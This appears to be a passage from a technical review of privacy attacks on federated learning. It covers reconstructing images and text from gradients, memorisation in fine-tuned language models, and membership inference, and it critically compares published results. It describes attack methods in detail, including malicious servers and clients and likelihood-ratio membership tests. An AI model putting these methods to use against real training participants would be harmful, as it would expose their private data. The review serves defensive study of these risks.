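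Researchers disagree on the reason. Du and colleagues think that in a trained network, small changes to the image alter the gradient too abruptly for the search to follow. Fan and colleagues think that a trained network reacts too little to new data. Guo and colleagues found that different images produce more similar gradients in a trained network, which makes the images harder to tell apart.

A network's architecture also affects how easily data can be reconstructed. Du and colleagues found that reconstruction became much harder when they removed skip connections, which are shortcuts in many image networks that carry a layer's input past the layer. Smaller convolutional filters also reduced leakage, while removing ReLU or dropout increased it.

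One of their results suggests that the search is often the weak point. They attacked GoogleNet, an image network built from repeated blocks, using only the gradient of its first block, which holds 2.27% of the parameters. The LPIPS error was 0.0879, compared with 0.2047 for the full gradient. The full gradient includes the first block's gradient, so it contained everything needed for the better reconstruction, but the attack could not make use of it.

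Fan and colleagues use this in their attack, FedLeak. It matches only the largest half of the gradient's elements, which tend to respond most strongly to the image. At each step of the search, it also computes the slope slightly ahead and takes a smaller step if that slope points the other way. On batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images, reconstructions scored 21.3 decibels when FedLeak matched half of the elements and 15.1 when it matched all of them.

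The choice of attack may also explain why the two sides report opposite effects of model size. Guo and colleagues, using the 2020 attack, found that a single image was harder to recover from a 50-layer network than a batch of 64 from an 18-layer one. Fan and colleagues, using FedLeak, recovered tissue images slightly better from a 34-layer network than from a ten-layer one. A larger model gives the attacker more equations but makes the search harder, and FedLeak handles the harder search better.

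Clients that fine-tune a large pre-trained model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) train a few small matrices added to the model and leave the rest unchanged, so they can send only those matrices. Guo and colleagues recovered small images, but not large ones, from the gradients of these matrices. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) extends the test to two to eight local steps, with 16 private images per client. Its generator-based attack, which uses additional spatial cues, improved with more local steps.

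### Compression

Many systems save bandwidth by rounding gradient values, which is called quantisation. Two-bit quantisation allows each value at most four levels. Du and colleagues found that this stopped their attacks on CIFAR-100, while the model lost no more than 5% in accuracy. An attack designed for altered gradients reached an LPIPS of 0.1168, just above their threshold. Clipping, which limits the size of the gradient, had almost no effect on reconstruction.

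Fan and colleagues report a much worse trade-off. On images of lung and colon tissue, quantisation pushed FedLeak's reconstructions below 10 decibels only at a level where the model's accuracy fell to 10%. They tested 32, 16, 8, 4 and 1 bits, but not the two-bit setting that had worked for Du and colleagues. Both results may be right for their own data and models. Unlike the calibrated noise of differential privacy, rounding comes with no mathematical limit on what an attacker can learn, so each system would need its own test.

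### Which types of attack work on FedAvg?

Guo and colleagues compared three types of attack and concluded that FedAvg itself can resist the most practical one, a direct search for matching data. They tested the 2020 attack on CIFAR-100 with one to five passes through the client's data. When the server treated the update as a single gradient, reconstructions scored 10.5 to 11.6 decibels. When it had the client's settings and could simulate the training, they scored 11.5 to 15.2. Having the settings improved the scores more than in the tests by Du and colleagues, but the images remained poor. The conclusion rests on a single attack that was five years old at the time.

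Attacks that search the inputs of a fixed image generator produced clear pictures under FedAvg. But when Guo and colleagues replaced the client's gradient with random noise, the generator still produced similar pictures from the label alone. A convincing picture of a dog may therefore reveal only that the client had a photograph labelled "dog". Other generator-based methods can recover actual pixels, but one worked only on networks with sigmoid activations, which are now uncommon, and another needed training data similar to the client's.

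A malicious server can reconstruct images far more successfully. Guo and colleagues tested an attack called Robbing the Fed, which inserts an extra layer at the front of the model so that different images activate different neurons. The attack recovered 60 or 61 of 64 images, even when all 64 were in one batch. A variant has also been designed for FedAvg. Guo and colleagues consider the threat small because clients who inspect the model could detect the extra layer.

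The attack on tabular data by Diana and colleagues, described above, also works when the client trains locally. They tested it under FedAvg on a client with 1,024 census records and a malicious server with 30 rounds. Extra local computation made the records harder to isolate, but the server still recovered at least a quarter of them perfectly in every setting and more than half in most. The low learning rate of 0.0001 probably helped the attack by keeping the client's parameters close to those the server had chosen.

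### A test with typical settings

To decide what counts as realistic, Fan and colleagues reviewed published applications, many of them medical, and the default settings of federated learning software. Batches typically had 16 to 64 examples, and clients usually trained for either one step or one pass through their data.

In the main test, 100 clients each had 200 microscope images of lung or colon tissue and trained a ten-layer network, starting from pre-trained weights. With batches of 16, one pass through a client's images took about 12 steps. The quality of FedLeak's reconstructions fell from 18.4 decibels after one step to 15.6 after four and 13.6 after twelve. The quality for the best earlier attack tested fell from 11.3 to 10.4.

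Three volunteers compared the original images with the reconstructions made after twelve steps. They found a strong overlap in content for 20.4% of FedLeak's images and 0.35% of the earlier attack's. FedLeak's images were recognisable this often even though their average LPIPS was 0.3447, more than three times the level that Du and colleagues call unrecognisable.

The server in this test knew the learning rate and batch size but had no similar images to learn from. The attack took about 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Extra steps helped, since most images were no longer recognisable after a full pass, but the results do not support relying on those steps alone to protect medical records. The extra steps also reduced the model's accuracy, from about 90% with one step per round to 85% with twelve.

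### Reconstructing the path between two models

FedLeak still treats the update as an approximate gradient. Other attacks model the client's training. *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022), an early example, describes recovering images after several passes with several batches in each. One approach is to guess the data, simulate the client's local training on it, and compare the resulting update with the real one. This takes a lot of computation when there are many steps.

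Surrogate model extension (SME), a 2023 method, avoids the simulation. It searches the straight line between the client's starting and final parameters for a model whose gradient points in the same direction as the whole update. *NL-SME* (2025) replaces the line with a curve because training rarely follows a straight path.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026) pointed out in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* that there may be no single model whose gradient equals the average gradient. In the earlier example, the average was 0.41, and the gradient may be exactly 0.41 somewhere between that parameter's starting and final values. But another parameter may reach its own average at a different point on the path. With thousands of parameters, there is usually no point where every gradient equals its average.

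The attack therefore computes the gradient of the made-up images at seven points along a curve and takes a weighted average. It adjusts the images and the shape of the curve together until this average points in the same direction as the client's update. The points do not have to be models the client passed through, since the attack needs only a good estimate of the average.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested the idea separately from the image search, using the true images and the full record of a client's training. They measured error as one minus the cosine of the angle to the average direction. Over 100 steps, the error was 0.0242 for the best single model on the true path and 0.0079 for an average over only two points on a fitted curve. Over 250 steps, the errors were 0.0446 and 0.0136.

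The full attack, run without access to the images or the intermediate models, produced these PSNR scores in decibels. FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters.

| Attack | CIFAR-100, 100 steps | CIFAR-100, 250 steps | FEMNIST, 100 steps | FEMNIST, 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching (2020) | 15.01 | 12.28 | 17.09 | 13.64 |
| One point on a line (2023) | 21.88 | 18.26 | 22.27 | 21.35 |
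| One point on a curve (2025) | 25.77 | 20.29 | 24.06 | 23.14 |
| Seven points on a curve (2026) | 26.52 | 23.20 | 25.34 | 24.37 |

The 2020 attack did about as badly here as in the tests by Guo and colleagues, but newer methods recovered good images after 100 or 250 steps. Most of the improvement at 100 steps came from the 2023 and 2025 methods, while averaging over several points mattered more on the longer path. Taking many steps therefore does not by itself prevent reconstruction.

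These results come from conditions that favour the attacker. The networks had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the images were at most 32 pixels wide. The attack recovered the labels first, and it worked less well when the images came from fewer classes. The 100 and 250 steps were 20 and 50 passes over the same images, with five batches per pass, whereas every extra step in the tissue test by Fan and colleagues added 16 new images. Ghosh and Bhattacharya overcame the blurring from many steps but did not show that an attacker can separate thousands of different images in one update.

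Their scores also show that LPIPS thresholds transfer poorly between papers. At 100 steps on CIFAR-100, their reconstructions had an LPIPS of 0.149, which Du and colleagues would call unrecognisable, but a PSNR of 26.5 decibels, far above the 18 that Du and colleagues require for a leak. Guo and colleagues report a better (lower) LPIPS, 0.114, for images with a PSNR of only 14.9 decibels.

### Which clients are most exposed?

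A failed attack shows only that one method did not recover the data under those conditions. A privacy guarantee must limit what any method could learn from the update, and local steps, large images and trained weights do not provide that limit. A server can also keep an update for years and attack it again when better methods appear. A client that relied on the failure of the 2020 attack could not have withdrawn its update when the later attacks were published.

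The risk is greatest when few examples contribute to an update and the parameters change only slightly. The total size of the client's dataset matters less than how much of it the client uses. Fan and colleagues varied the dataset from 50 to 250 images and found almost no difference in reconstruction when the client took a single training step on 32 of them. Simple images are also easier to recover. On the tissue data, reconstructions scored 19.6 decibels for the fifth of images with the least variation between neighbouring pixels and 16.1 for the fifth with the most.

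The risk of reconstruction is higher in early rounds, especially if the model starts from random weights. An institution that takes part in every round is exposed to this risk, although it may have enough data to take many training steps on different records, which makes reconstruction harder. A phone may join only once, but it may have very little data, which makes its records easier to reconstruct.

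FedAvg's local steps may give no protection to a client with little data. In their test of compression, Du and colleagues gave the client under attack ten images, a batch size of ten and one pass through the data. This client therefore took only one step under FedAvg, so without compression the server would have received the same gradient as in FedSGD.

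## What can be recovered when only the combined model is visible?

An observer who sees only successive global models can usually learn the average of the cohort's updates, but not any single client's update. Other clients are in this position, and so is a server that uses secure aggregation. In FedSGD, averaging over clients hinders reconstruction for the same reason that a larger batch does. If 16 clients each compute a gradient on eight sentences, and the server averages the gradients with equal weight, the result equals the gradient of one batch of 128 sentences.

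Even a small cohort can produce too much text for earlier exact attacks. *DAGER*, a 2024 attack that tests every token in the vocabulary, fails when a batch has more tokens than the model's hidden dimension. Ten clients with eight 16-token sentences each contribute 1,280 tokens, which exceeds GPT-2's hidden dimension of 768. Shrikanth and colleagues reported the first exact recovery of other clients' sentences from an average of this kind.

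### Finding the other clients' sentences

The attacker is an honest-but-curious client that helps to fine-tune a language model. It subtracts its own gradient to isolate the average gradient of the others, then looks for the tokens they used. Many language models have one embedding matrix for input tokens and another for predicting tokens. In the first matrix, only the rows of tokens that occur in the input receive a gradient, so the attacker can identify those tokens from the non-zero rows, however large the batch. In one test, this step found 866 of 921 tokens, with no false positives. GPT-2 uses a single matrix for both, and prediction gives nearly all of its rows a gradient, so the attacker had to keep 4,096 candidates to capture 875 of the 906 true tokens.

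The attacker then assembles candidate sentences one token at a time. The gradient of the output layer has a row for each token, containing the sum of the model's internal states just before each occurrence of that token. The attacker runs a partial sentence through its own copy of the model and compares the resulting state with each row. A close match suggests that the token came next. The attacker also favours continuations to which the language model assigns a high probability. In one test with 128 sentences, the attack recovered 100 using both signals, 48 using only the gradient comparison, and none using only the language model's probabilities.

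Most candidates are wrong, so the attacker checks each one. It computes the gradient the candidate would produce by itself and tests, token by token, whether the others' average contains the same gradient at a reduced scale. If the candidate is correct, the scale should be the same for every token. But a token that also occurs in somebody else's sentence can fail the test because its gradient mixes several contributions, so the attacker accepts a candidate if at least three tokens pass at nearly the same scale. One of them must be close to the end, so that the attacker does not mistake the first half of a sentence for the whole.

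Finally, the attacker subtracts the gradients of all accepted sentences and starts again. A sentence with only two tokens that no other sentence contains may fail at first, but its other tokens can also pass once the attacker has subtracted the sentences that share them. The attacker stops when a round finds nothing new.

### How much the attack recovered

Shrikanth and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, which have hidden dimensions of 768, 1,024 and 4,096. The private text came from film reviews, emails from the energy company Enron, and medical articles. In the main tests, 4 to 32 clients each contributed 8 to 128 sentences, cut to 8 or 16 tokens.

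With four clients and 32 film-review sentences per client, the attack on Pythia-160M recovered 51 of the 128 sentences in its first pass. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, with no false ones. The number of tokens in the batch was 2.7 times the model's hidden dimension. The paper's headline result is that the attack recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages in which the number of tokens was up to four times the hidden dimension. Only one tested combination has exactly that ratio, GPT-J-6B with 1,024 sentences of 16 tokens. The text recovered from the emails included a home address, telephone numbers and a remark about a doctor's appointment.

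Recovery fell steeply in larger averages. On Pythia-160M, with sentences of 16 tokens, the numbers of exact sentences were:

| Sentences in the average | Tokens relative to hidden dimension | Film reviews | Emails | Medical text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.7 times | 100 | 123 | 117 |
| 512 | 10.7 times | 42 | 48 | 76 |

For a fixed number of sentences, the number of clients made little difference. From 512 eight-token film-review sentences, the attack recovered 43.2% when 64 clients supplied eight sentences each and 40.8% when four clients supplied 128 each. Adding clients to a round therefore protected the others mainly by adding text.

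One cause of the decline is that the check relies on a layer that can separate only as many distinct tokens as it has neurons. This limit is looser than *DAGER*'s because the layer is wider than the hidden dimension and a repeated token counts only once. Repetition causes a different problem because the gradients of common words combine contributions from many sentences. If no sentence passes the check, the attacker has nothing to subtract and cannot continue.

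The largest test had 65,536 tokens, and Shrikanth and colleagues report that recovery approaches zero as the average covers more tokens. A round with 50 phones, the low end of the usual range, would exceed that if each phone contributed 100 sentences of 16 tokens. The attack is a more realistic threat to a few institutions that take a single step on small batches.

### Longer text and other architectures

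The paper's abstract reports a precision of 100%, meaning that every sentence the attack accepted was correct. This held for short film reviews, whatever the number of clients or the batch size. On emails, with four clients and eight texts each, the attack recovered everything when the texts were cut to 48 tokens or fewer. Precision fell to 80% at 64 tokens and 66.7% at 96, the longest setting.

Li and Li's *SOMP* handles much longer text, though without exact verification. The paper calls its input an aggregated gradient, but it comes from a single client's batch. For FedSGD with equal weights, the calculation would be the same if the texts came from different clients. On GPT-J-6B, with batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens, the attack scored 76.4 for overlap with the original text, compared with 31.6 for *DAGER*. It is unclear which measure these scores use. The main table labels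 them ROUGE-L, which measures the longest matching sequence of words, but an appendix repeats the table's figures for batches of four and eight as ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs. An attacker using this method gets readable but partly incorrect text and cannot be sure which details are true.

Shrikanth and colleagues also ran *DAGER* and *SOMP* on their own test data, and neither recovered a single exact sentence, even in small batches. This comparison exaggerates the new attack's advantage. *DAGER* cannot recover the last token of a sentence in this setting, because the model never uses that token to predict another, and a reconstruction missing only that token counts as a failure. Shrikanth and colleagues also had no code for *SOMP* from Li and Li, so they wrote their own version. The new attack still did better in almost every setting on measures that give credit for partial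 matches.

The full attack also needs a parallel-residual model, in which each block's attention and feed-forward layers run in parallel rather than in sequence. In the first block of such a model, the input to the feed-forward layer depends only on the token, so the attacker can calculate it in advance. The Pythia models and GPT-J have this design, but GPT-2 and Mistral-7B do not. On GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were correct, and it found nothing in averages of 512 sentences. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 short film-review sentences.

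### Local steps are still an open question

These results apply more clearly to FedSGD than to FedAvg, because the attack's derivation assumes one raw gradient per client. Shrikanth and colleagues compare the two protocols in an appendix, but each client takes only one local step, and their "FedAvg" differs only in giving more weight to clients with more data. The attack recovered 101 sentences with this weighting and 100 without it.

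Another experiment tested 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps, and recovery did not change. The paper does not explain how the attack handles several steps. The attack checks each candidate against a gradient at the starting parameters and tolerates errors of only about 0.5%. If the learning rate is low enough, the clients' parameters hardly move and the check may still work. At higher rates, the later gradients should differ too much for the check to work, unless the attacker corrects for the change.

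Li and Li provide better evidence about local steps, but only for a single client's update. They attacked GPT-2 after the client had made 2 to 20 passes over its film reviews in batches of four. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the ROUGE-1 score for single-word overlap fell only from 99.1 after two passes to 95.7 after twenty. With ten passes and a learning rate of 0.00001, it was 99.8. Many local steps therefore did little to protect this client's text at low learning rates. Neither paper establishes how well an attacker can separate the updates of many clients after each has taken its own series of local steps.

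How the server applies the average can also interfere with the attack. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered nothing when the server used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the change to each parameter. In the first round, Adam changes nearly all parameters by the same amount and preserves little more than the direction of each change, up or down, so simple subtraction no longer yields the average gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for Adam might still succeed.

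### Clipping and noise

Clipping did not reduce recovery, and the attack still found 100 of 128 sentences. This is expected because clipping shortens a client's gradient without changing its direction, and the attack estimates the scale of each sentence anyway.

Adding random noise to the gradient reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. But the attack depends on a close numerical match, so a little noise can make it reject a correct sentence that is still partly recoverable from the gradient. Li and Li measured partial recovery from a film review's gradient, using GPT-2. The ROUGE-1 score was 78.1 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.00001, 26.7 at 0.0001 and 9.6 at 0.0005. Weak noise can therefore leave most of the words recoverable, although this test used a single review with no other clients' text mixed in. Neither experiment combined clipping with noise calibrated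 to it, as differential privacy requires, so neither provides a guarantee against other attacks.

### Images from the combined model

Experiments with images have produced much weaker results. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) gave each of ten clients four to eight sketches of subjects such as stars, clouds and circles. The clients trained only the last layer of a pretrained classifier, for one step. An honest-but-curious server saw the global model before and after the round and tried to determine how many sketches of each class the clients had.

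| Clients in the average | Sketches | Labels correctly counted | Score for guessing equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 87.5% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 12 | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 28 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 56 | 75.0% | 80.0% |

With five or ten clients, the attack's class counts were less accurate than an assumption of equal numbers for every class. The average still revealed something, because with two or more clients every class the attack reported was one that some client had. The poor counts may also be due to this particular attack, which modeled the average as a mixture of gradients from typical public sketches, while Perifanis and Pavlidis had deliberately given the clients sketches that the model found difficult.

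The server also tried to reconstruct the sketches, but got generic examples of each class that did not resemble the clients' drawings. It got the same result from a single client's update, so averaging did not cause the failure. The last layer receives only a summary of each image, and many different sketches produce nearly the same gradient there. A gradient for the whole model would contain more information about the drawings.

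A malicious client may be able to make the average more revealing. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) builds on the observation that poorly trained models leak more. The attacker sends harmful updates to hold back training, for example by reversing the sign of its gradient. It then takes the difference between two global models and searches for a set of images, covering all clients, that would produce that difference. To keep the images plausible, it generates them with a pretrained autoencoder, which can turn short codes into images.

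The experiments used handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, with ten clients that each took five local steps on batches of 100 images. All three kinds of harmful update led to lower reconstruction errors than passive observation. Reversing the gradient tended to work best, but it also cut the model's accuracy on digits from 81.4% to 48.1%, a drop the server would probably detect. A subtler method, which trained the model to respond to a hidden pattern, had a small effect. With one common way of setting the initial weights, it reduced the reconstruction error on digits from 0.291 to 0.278 after ten rounds.

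The reconstructions do not establish that the attacker recovered particular images rather than typical ones. In the first round, passive observation gave average errors as low as 0.29 for digits and 0.33 for clothing. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a plain grey image of average brightness would have errors of about 0.31 and 0.35. The autoencoder can also produce recognisable shapes without any information about the clients.

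Yue and colleagues also found that defences sometimes reduced the reconstruction error. One such defence, in which the server discards unusual updates to protect the model from sabotage, leaves fewer clients in the average and can slow training. Noise added by the clients also slowed training, which lowered the error in the first 20 rounds, but strong noise raised it later. The reconstructions were poor throughout, so it is unclear whether these changes would affect anyone's privacy. Yue and colleagues point out that encrypting the updates does not stop an attack by a fellow client, because the attacker uses the global model that the server sends to everyone.

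### What the finished model can repeat

An outsider who has only the finished model cannot compare training rounds. But language models memorise some of their training text, and anyone who can prompt the model may be able to extract it. The usual test for memorisation is to enter the beginning of a training text and check whether the model continues it correctly.

Early evidence suggested that federated training reduces memorisation. In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) studied a next-word predictor at Google with 1.3 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They inserted unusual phrases into the training data and tested whether the model had learned them. Grouping the data by user, which federated learning does automatically, reduced memorisation the most. FedAvg with larger effective batches reduced it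 further. A likely reason is that a phrase repeated by one person affects only that person's update, and averaging with many other updates dilutes it. In central training on shuffled data, the same phrase can appear in many batches.

Tests on larger models are less reassuring. In *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs*, Bossy, Vignoud and colleagues (2025) simulated three institutions fine-tuning models together on medical questions and answers. They mixed in real patient records and repeated 30% of the records ten times. After training, they entered 10 to 500 tokens from a record and checked whether the model produced the next 50. Federated training generally led to less memorisation than central training, but to slightly more in Llama 2 7B. They still found "alarmingly high rates of memorization" when clients trained all the parameters.

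Training only LoRA's small added matrices reduced memorisation by a factor of up to ten with little loss of accuracy. In a test that trained Llama 3.2 3B centrally, the model with the smallest matrices reproduced none of the repeated records exactly. With the largest matrices, it reproduced 49.8% of them, but only 0.63% of the records that occurred once. LoRA's benefit here applies to the finished model and does not mean that the updates sent during training are safe from reconstruction.

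Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, found no clear advantage for federated training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B with three clients and used plagiarism detection software to compare its answers with the training texts. The software looked for copied passages, paraphrases and similar ideas. These are the shares of prompts that produced a match with any client's text:

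| Task | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 0.558% | 0.433% |
| Dialogue | 3.417% | 3.992% |
| Question answering | 2.150% | 2.917% |
| Classification | 0% | 0% |

For classification, the model's answers were typically one token long, too short for the software to detect a match, so the zeros do not show that the data was safe.

Udsa and colleagues attribute the difference from the 2020 results to the text tested. The earlier experiment tested unusual phrases inserted for the experiment, while theirs tested ordinary training text. The number of clients may also matter, since averaging over three clients dilutes each one's data far less than averaging over many phone users. This could help explain why Bossy and colleagues, who also used three clients, still found so much memorisation.

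Udsa and colleagues also tested whether one client's text could lead the model to reproduce another's. In question answering, the model's output matched text from the client that supplied the prompt 1.450% of the time and text from a given other client 0.813% of the time. In dialogue the rates were almost equal, at 1.533% and 1.446%. Some of the dialogue matches may be stock phrases common to many conversations, because memorisation of specific text should produce more matches with the client that supplied the prompt.

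The rates also depended on how the model was trained and used. In dialogue, switching to another standard method of sampling words raised the rate of matches with other clients' text from 1.446% to 2.996%. In question answering, replacing FedAvg with FedProx, which keeps each client's parameters closer to the global model, raised the rate from 0.813% to 2.146%. A low rate under one setting is therefore weak evidence that the finished model will not reveal training text under another.

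## Can membership be inferred from the shared global model?

Inferring whether a client trained on a given record, known as membership inference, is easier than extracting text. In tests with a few clients, attackers who saw only the global model did clearly better than chance, but they mistook many non-members for members. The strongest results come from attackers who could examine each client's update.

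### Why training leaves a trace

Training lowers a model's loss on its training records. It also lowers the loss on other, similar records, but usually by less, and a model is overfitted when the difference is large. For example, a classifier might give the correct diagnosis a probability of 95% for a patient in the training data and 70% for a similar patient who isn't. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, so the two patients have losses of 0.05 and 0.36. An attacker who knows the correct diagnosis can compute the loss from the model's predicted probabilities alone.

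An attacker who has a client's gradient can also use its direction to infer membership. In FedSGD, this gradient is the average of the gradients of the client's records, so it points slightly towards each of them. Suppose a client has 100 records whose gradients have equal length and are all at right angles to one another. The cosine between the average and any one record's gradient is 1/√100, or 0.1. For a record the client didn't train on, whose gradient is at right angles to all the others, the cosine is 0. If the attacker sees only the average over 16 such clients, and all 1,600 gradients are at right angles to one another, the cosine for a member falls to 1/√1,600, or 0.025. Real gradients overlap, so the attacker has to distinguish this small contribution from chance similarity.

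### Testing a single record

According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), early attacks compared every record's loss with the same threshold. This works poorly because some records are harder to learn than others. A model may have a low loss on a clear photograph of a cat that it never trained on, and a high loss on a blurred one that it did train on.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, addressed this with a likelihood-ratio test that sets a separate standard for each record:

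1. The attacker gathers data similar to the training data and trains many models, some with the target record and some without it.
2. The attacker runs the record through all these models and notes a score, such as the loss.
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record and another to the scores from models that did not.
4. The attacker runs the record through the real model and computes how likely the resulting score is under each distribution.
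5. The attacker divides the first likelihood by the second and treats the record as a member if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

Suppose a blurred photograph has an average loss of 1.0 in models that trained on it and 2.0 in models that did not, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. If its loss in the real model is 1.2, the likelihood ratio is about 28, which is strong evidence of membership. A clear photograph might have average losses of 0.1 and 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.1. If its loss in the real model is 0.2, the ratio is about 0.6, which slightly favours non-membership. A single loss threshold of 1.0 would have given the opposite answer for both photographs.

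If the two distributions are correct, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other test on the same score can identify more members at the same false-alarm rate. The test may fall short of this if the real losses do not follow a normal distribution (*Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models*, 2025). It also requires a lot of computation, and a server or client in federated learning may not have enough similar data to train the extra models.

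### True and false positives

The true-positive rate is the share of members that an attack correctly identifies. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly identifies as members. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people were in the training data, and an attack has a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 50 members and 99 non-members, so about two out of three people it flags were not in the data. If the false-positive rate were 0.1%, the attack would flag only about ten non-members, and about five out of six flagged people would be members.

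Average accuracy does not show this difference. Researchers usually measure it on a test set with equal numbers of members and non-members, where guessing gives 50%. An attack that flags 10% of the members and no non-members has an accuracy of 55%, and so does one that flags 55% of the members and 45% of the non-members. Among the 10,000 people, the first attack would flag ten members and no non-members. The second would flag 55 members and 4,455 non-members, so the attacker would learn almost nothing about any of them.

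Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Most earlier attacks did poorly by this measure, and the likelihood-ratio test was ten times as powerful. Many papers also report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Like accuracy, the AUC is a poor measure of performance at very low false-positive rates.

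### Early tests on servers and fellow clients

Some membership attacks on federated learning need individual clients' updates, others need only the sequence of global models, and some need only the final global model.

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, compared a server that saw every update with a participant that saw only the global models. They trained a neural network to recognise members from the loss, outputs and gradients at several points in training. Four clients trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, or simpler networks on shopping histories (Purchase100) and hospital discharge records (Texas100). The table gives the accuracy of the attacks, with 50% for guessing:

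| Data and model | Passive server | Active server | Passive participant | Active participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 85.1% | 92.1% | 73.1% | 76.3% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 79.2% | 87.3% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Purchase100 | 72.4% | 82.5% | 65.8% | 69.8% |
| Texas100 | 66.4% | 71.7% | 62.4% | 66.4% |

The active participant changes its model to raise the loss on the target record, then uploads the model. If another client has that record, its training sharply lowers the loss again, which the attacker can detect. The active server can do the same and stop sending the target client the combined model, so that the client's own data has more influence on the model it trains. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) describes a more recent attack in which malicious clients also craft their updates to reveal membership.

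Membership inference improved later in training, when the model started to fit individual records, whereas reconstruction usually works best early. For AlexNet, the passive server inferred membership with 57.4% accuracy when it observed rounds between 5 and 25, and 85.1% when it observed rounds between 100 and 300. The passive participant's accuracy fell from 89.0% with two clients to 67.2% with five, because the average reflected more data from other clients.

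These tests favoured the attacker, who already knew between 4,000 and 15,000 members and used them to train the attack. In the participant's attacks on CIFAR-100, each of the four clients had 30,000 images from a dataset of 60,000, so many images belonged to several clients, which probably made them easier to detect. Nasr and colleagues reported only the accuracy of the federated attacks, so it is unclear how many members an attacker could have identified with few false alarms.

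A passive participant is also hard to catch, because its updates look normal. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) tested a server that sends clients a secret batch of data and asks for a fingerprint of the batch's gradient. The server caught participants who had altered the model, unless they kept a clean copy for answering. Passive attackers could be detected only by their delay in answering, and no setting did this reliably without also flagging honest clients on slow connections.

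### Attacks that use individual updates

*FedMIA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the likelihood-ratio test to a server that receives every client's update but has no similar data for training its own models. The server uses the other clients' updates for comparison instead. The researchers assume that no two clients have the same record, so if the target client trained on it, the others did not.

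In each round, the server computes the cosine between the record's gradient and each client's update. It fits a normal distribution to the other clients' cosines, leaving out extremely high ones in case they come from clients that also have the record. The score is the share of this distribution below the target client's cosine. If the other cosines average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the target client's is 0.04, the score is 0.98. The server averages the scores over all rounds and compares the result with a threshold. This is a one-sided version of the test because the server has no distribution for clients that did train on the record.

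With ten clients, 300 rounds and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 67.0% of the members on CIFAR-100 with AlexNet and 68.7% with ResNet-18. On photographs of skin conditions, it identified 62.3% and 31.8%, respectively. A simple loss threshold identified less than 0.4% in all four cases. Adding clients did not protect the target, since the server still received its update separately. The attack became stronger as the number of clients rose from 5 to 30, probably because the server had more clients to compare the target with.

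In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100, also with ten clients, and identified only 12.4% of the members. They trained for 100 rounds instead of 300. This may explain much of the difference, because Zhu and colleagues found that the attack kept improving until about round 200. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that secure aggregation blocks the attack.

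Such attacks are harder to carry out on fine-tuned language models. A pretrained model needs few passes through the new data, so it has less opportunity to memorise the texts. Different texts also produce similar gradients, which makes them harder to tell apart. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that FedMIA had an AUC of 0.49 to 0.56 on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, where random guessing would score 0.5.

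Their own attack, ProjRes, uses one client's gradient from a single round. Like *DAGER*, it tests whether a vector lies in the space that a linear layer's gradient spans. The server runs a candidate text through the model to get the layer's input vector, then measures the residual, which is the part of this vector outside that space. A text from the client's batch should have a residual close to zero.

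Deng and colleagues tested four language models with 30 clients, each of which took one training step on 16 texts. The clients trained only adapters, small layers added to the model. The AUC was 1.00 for all four models on two collections of short sentences, 0.88 to 0.94 on restaurant and business tips from Yelp, and 0.73 to 0.87 on longer film reviews. Each test had only 100 members and 100 non-members, too few to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Even if an attack produces no false positives among 100 non-members, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as 3%. In the example with 10,000 people, that would mean nearly 300 false positives.

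Deng and colleagues' tests with large batches suggest that membership could be inferred from an average over clients, though they did not attack one. Under FedSGD with equal weights, 64 clients with 16 sentences each are equivalent to one batch of 1,024. For a batch of that size on Qwen2.5 14B, the attack's AUC was 0.96 when the client trained LoRA matrices and 0.64 when it trained one type of adapter. An attacker with only the average might therefore learn that somebody in the cohort had used a text, but not who. These numbers need checking, because the paper gives identical scores for batches of 384 and 640 in all five configurations, and again for batches of 512 and 786, which looks like a copying error.

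The paper's results do not support the abstract's further claim that ProjRes remains effective under strong differential privacy. With a noise level of 0.1, its AUC on short sentences fell to between 0.52 and 0.58, close to guessing. The noise also made the model nearly useless, reducing its accuracy from 91% to 51%.

### Attacks on the finished model

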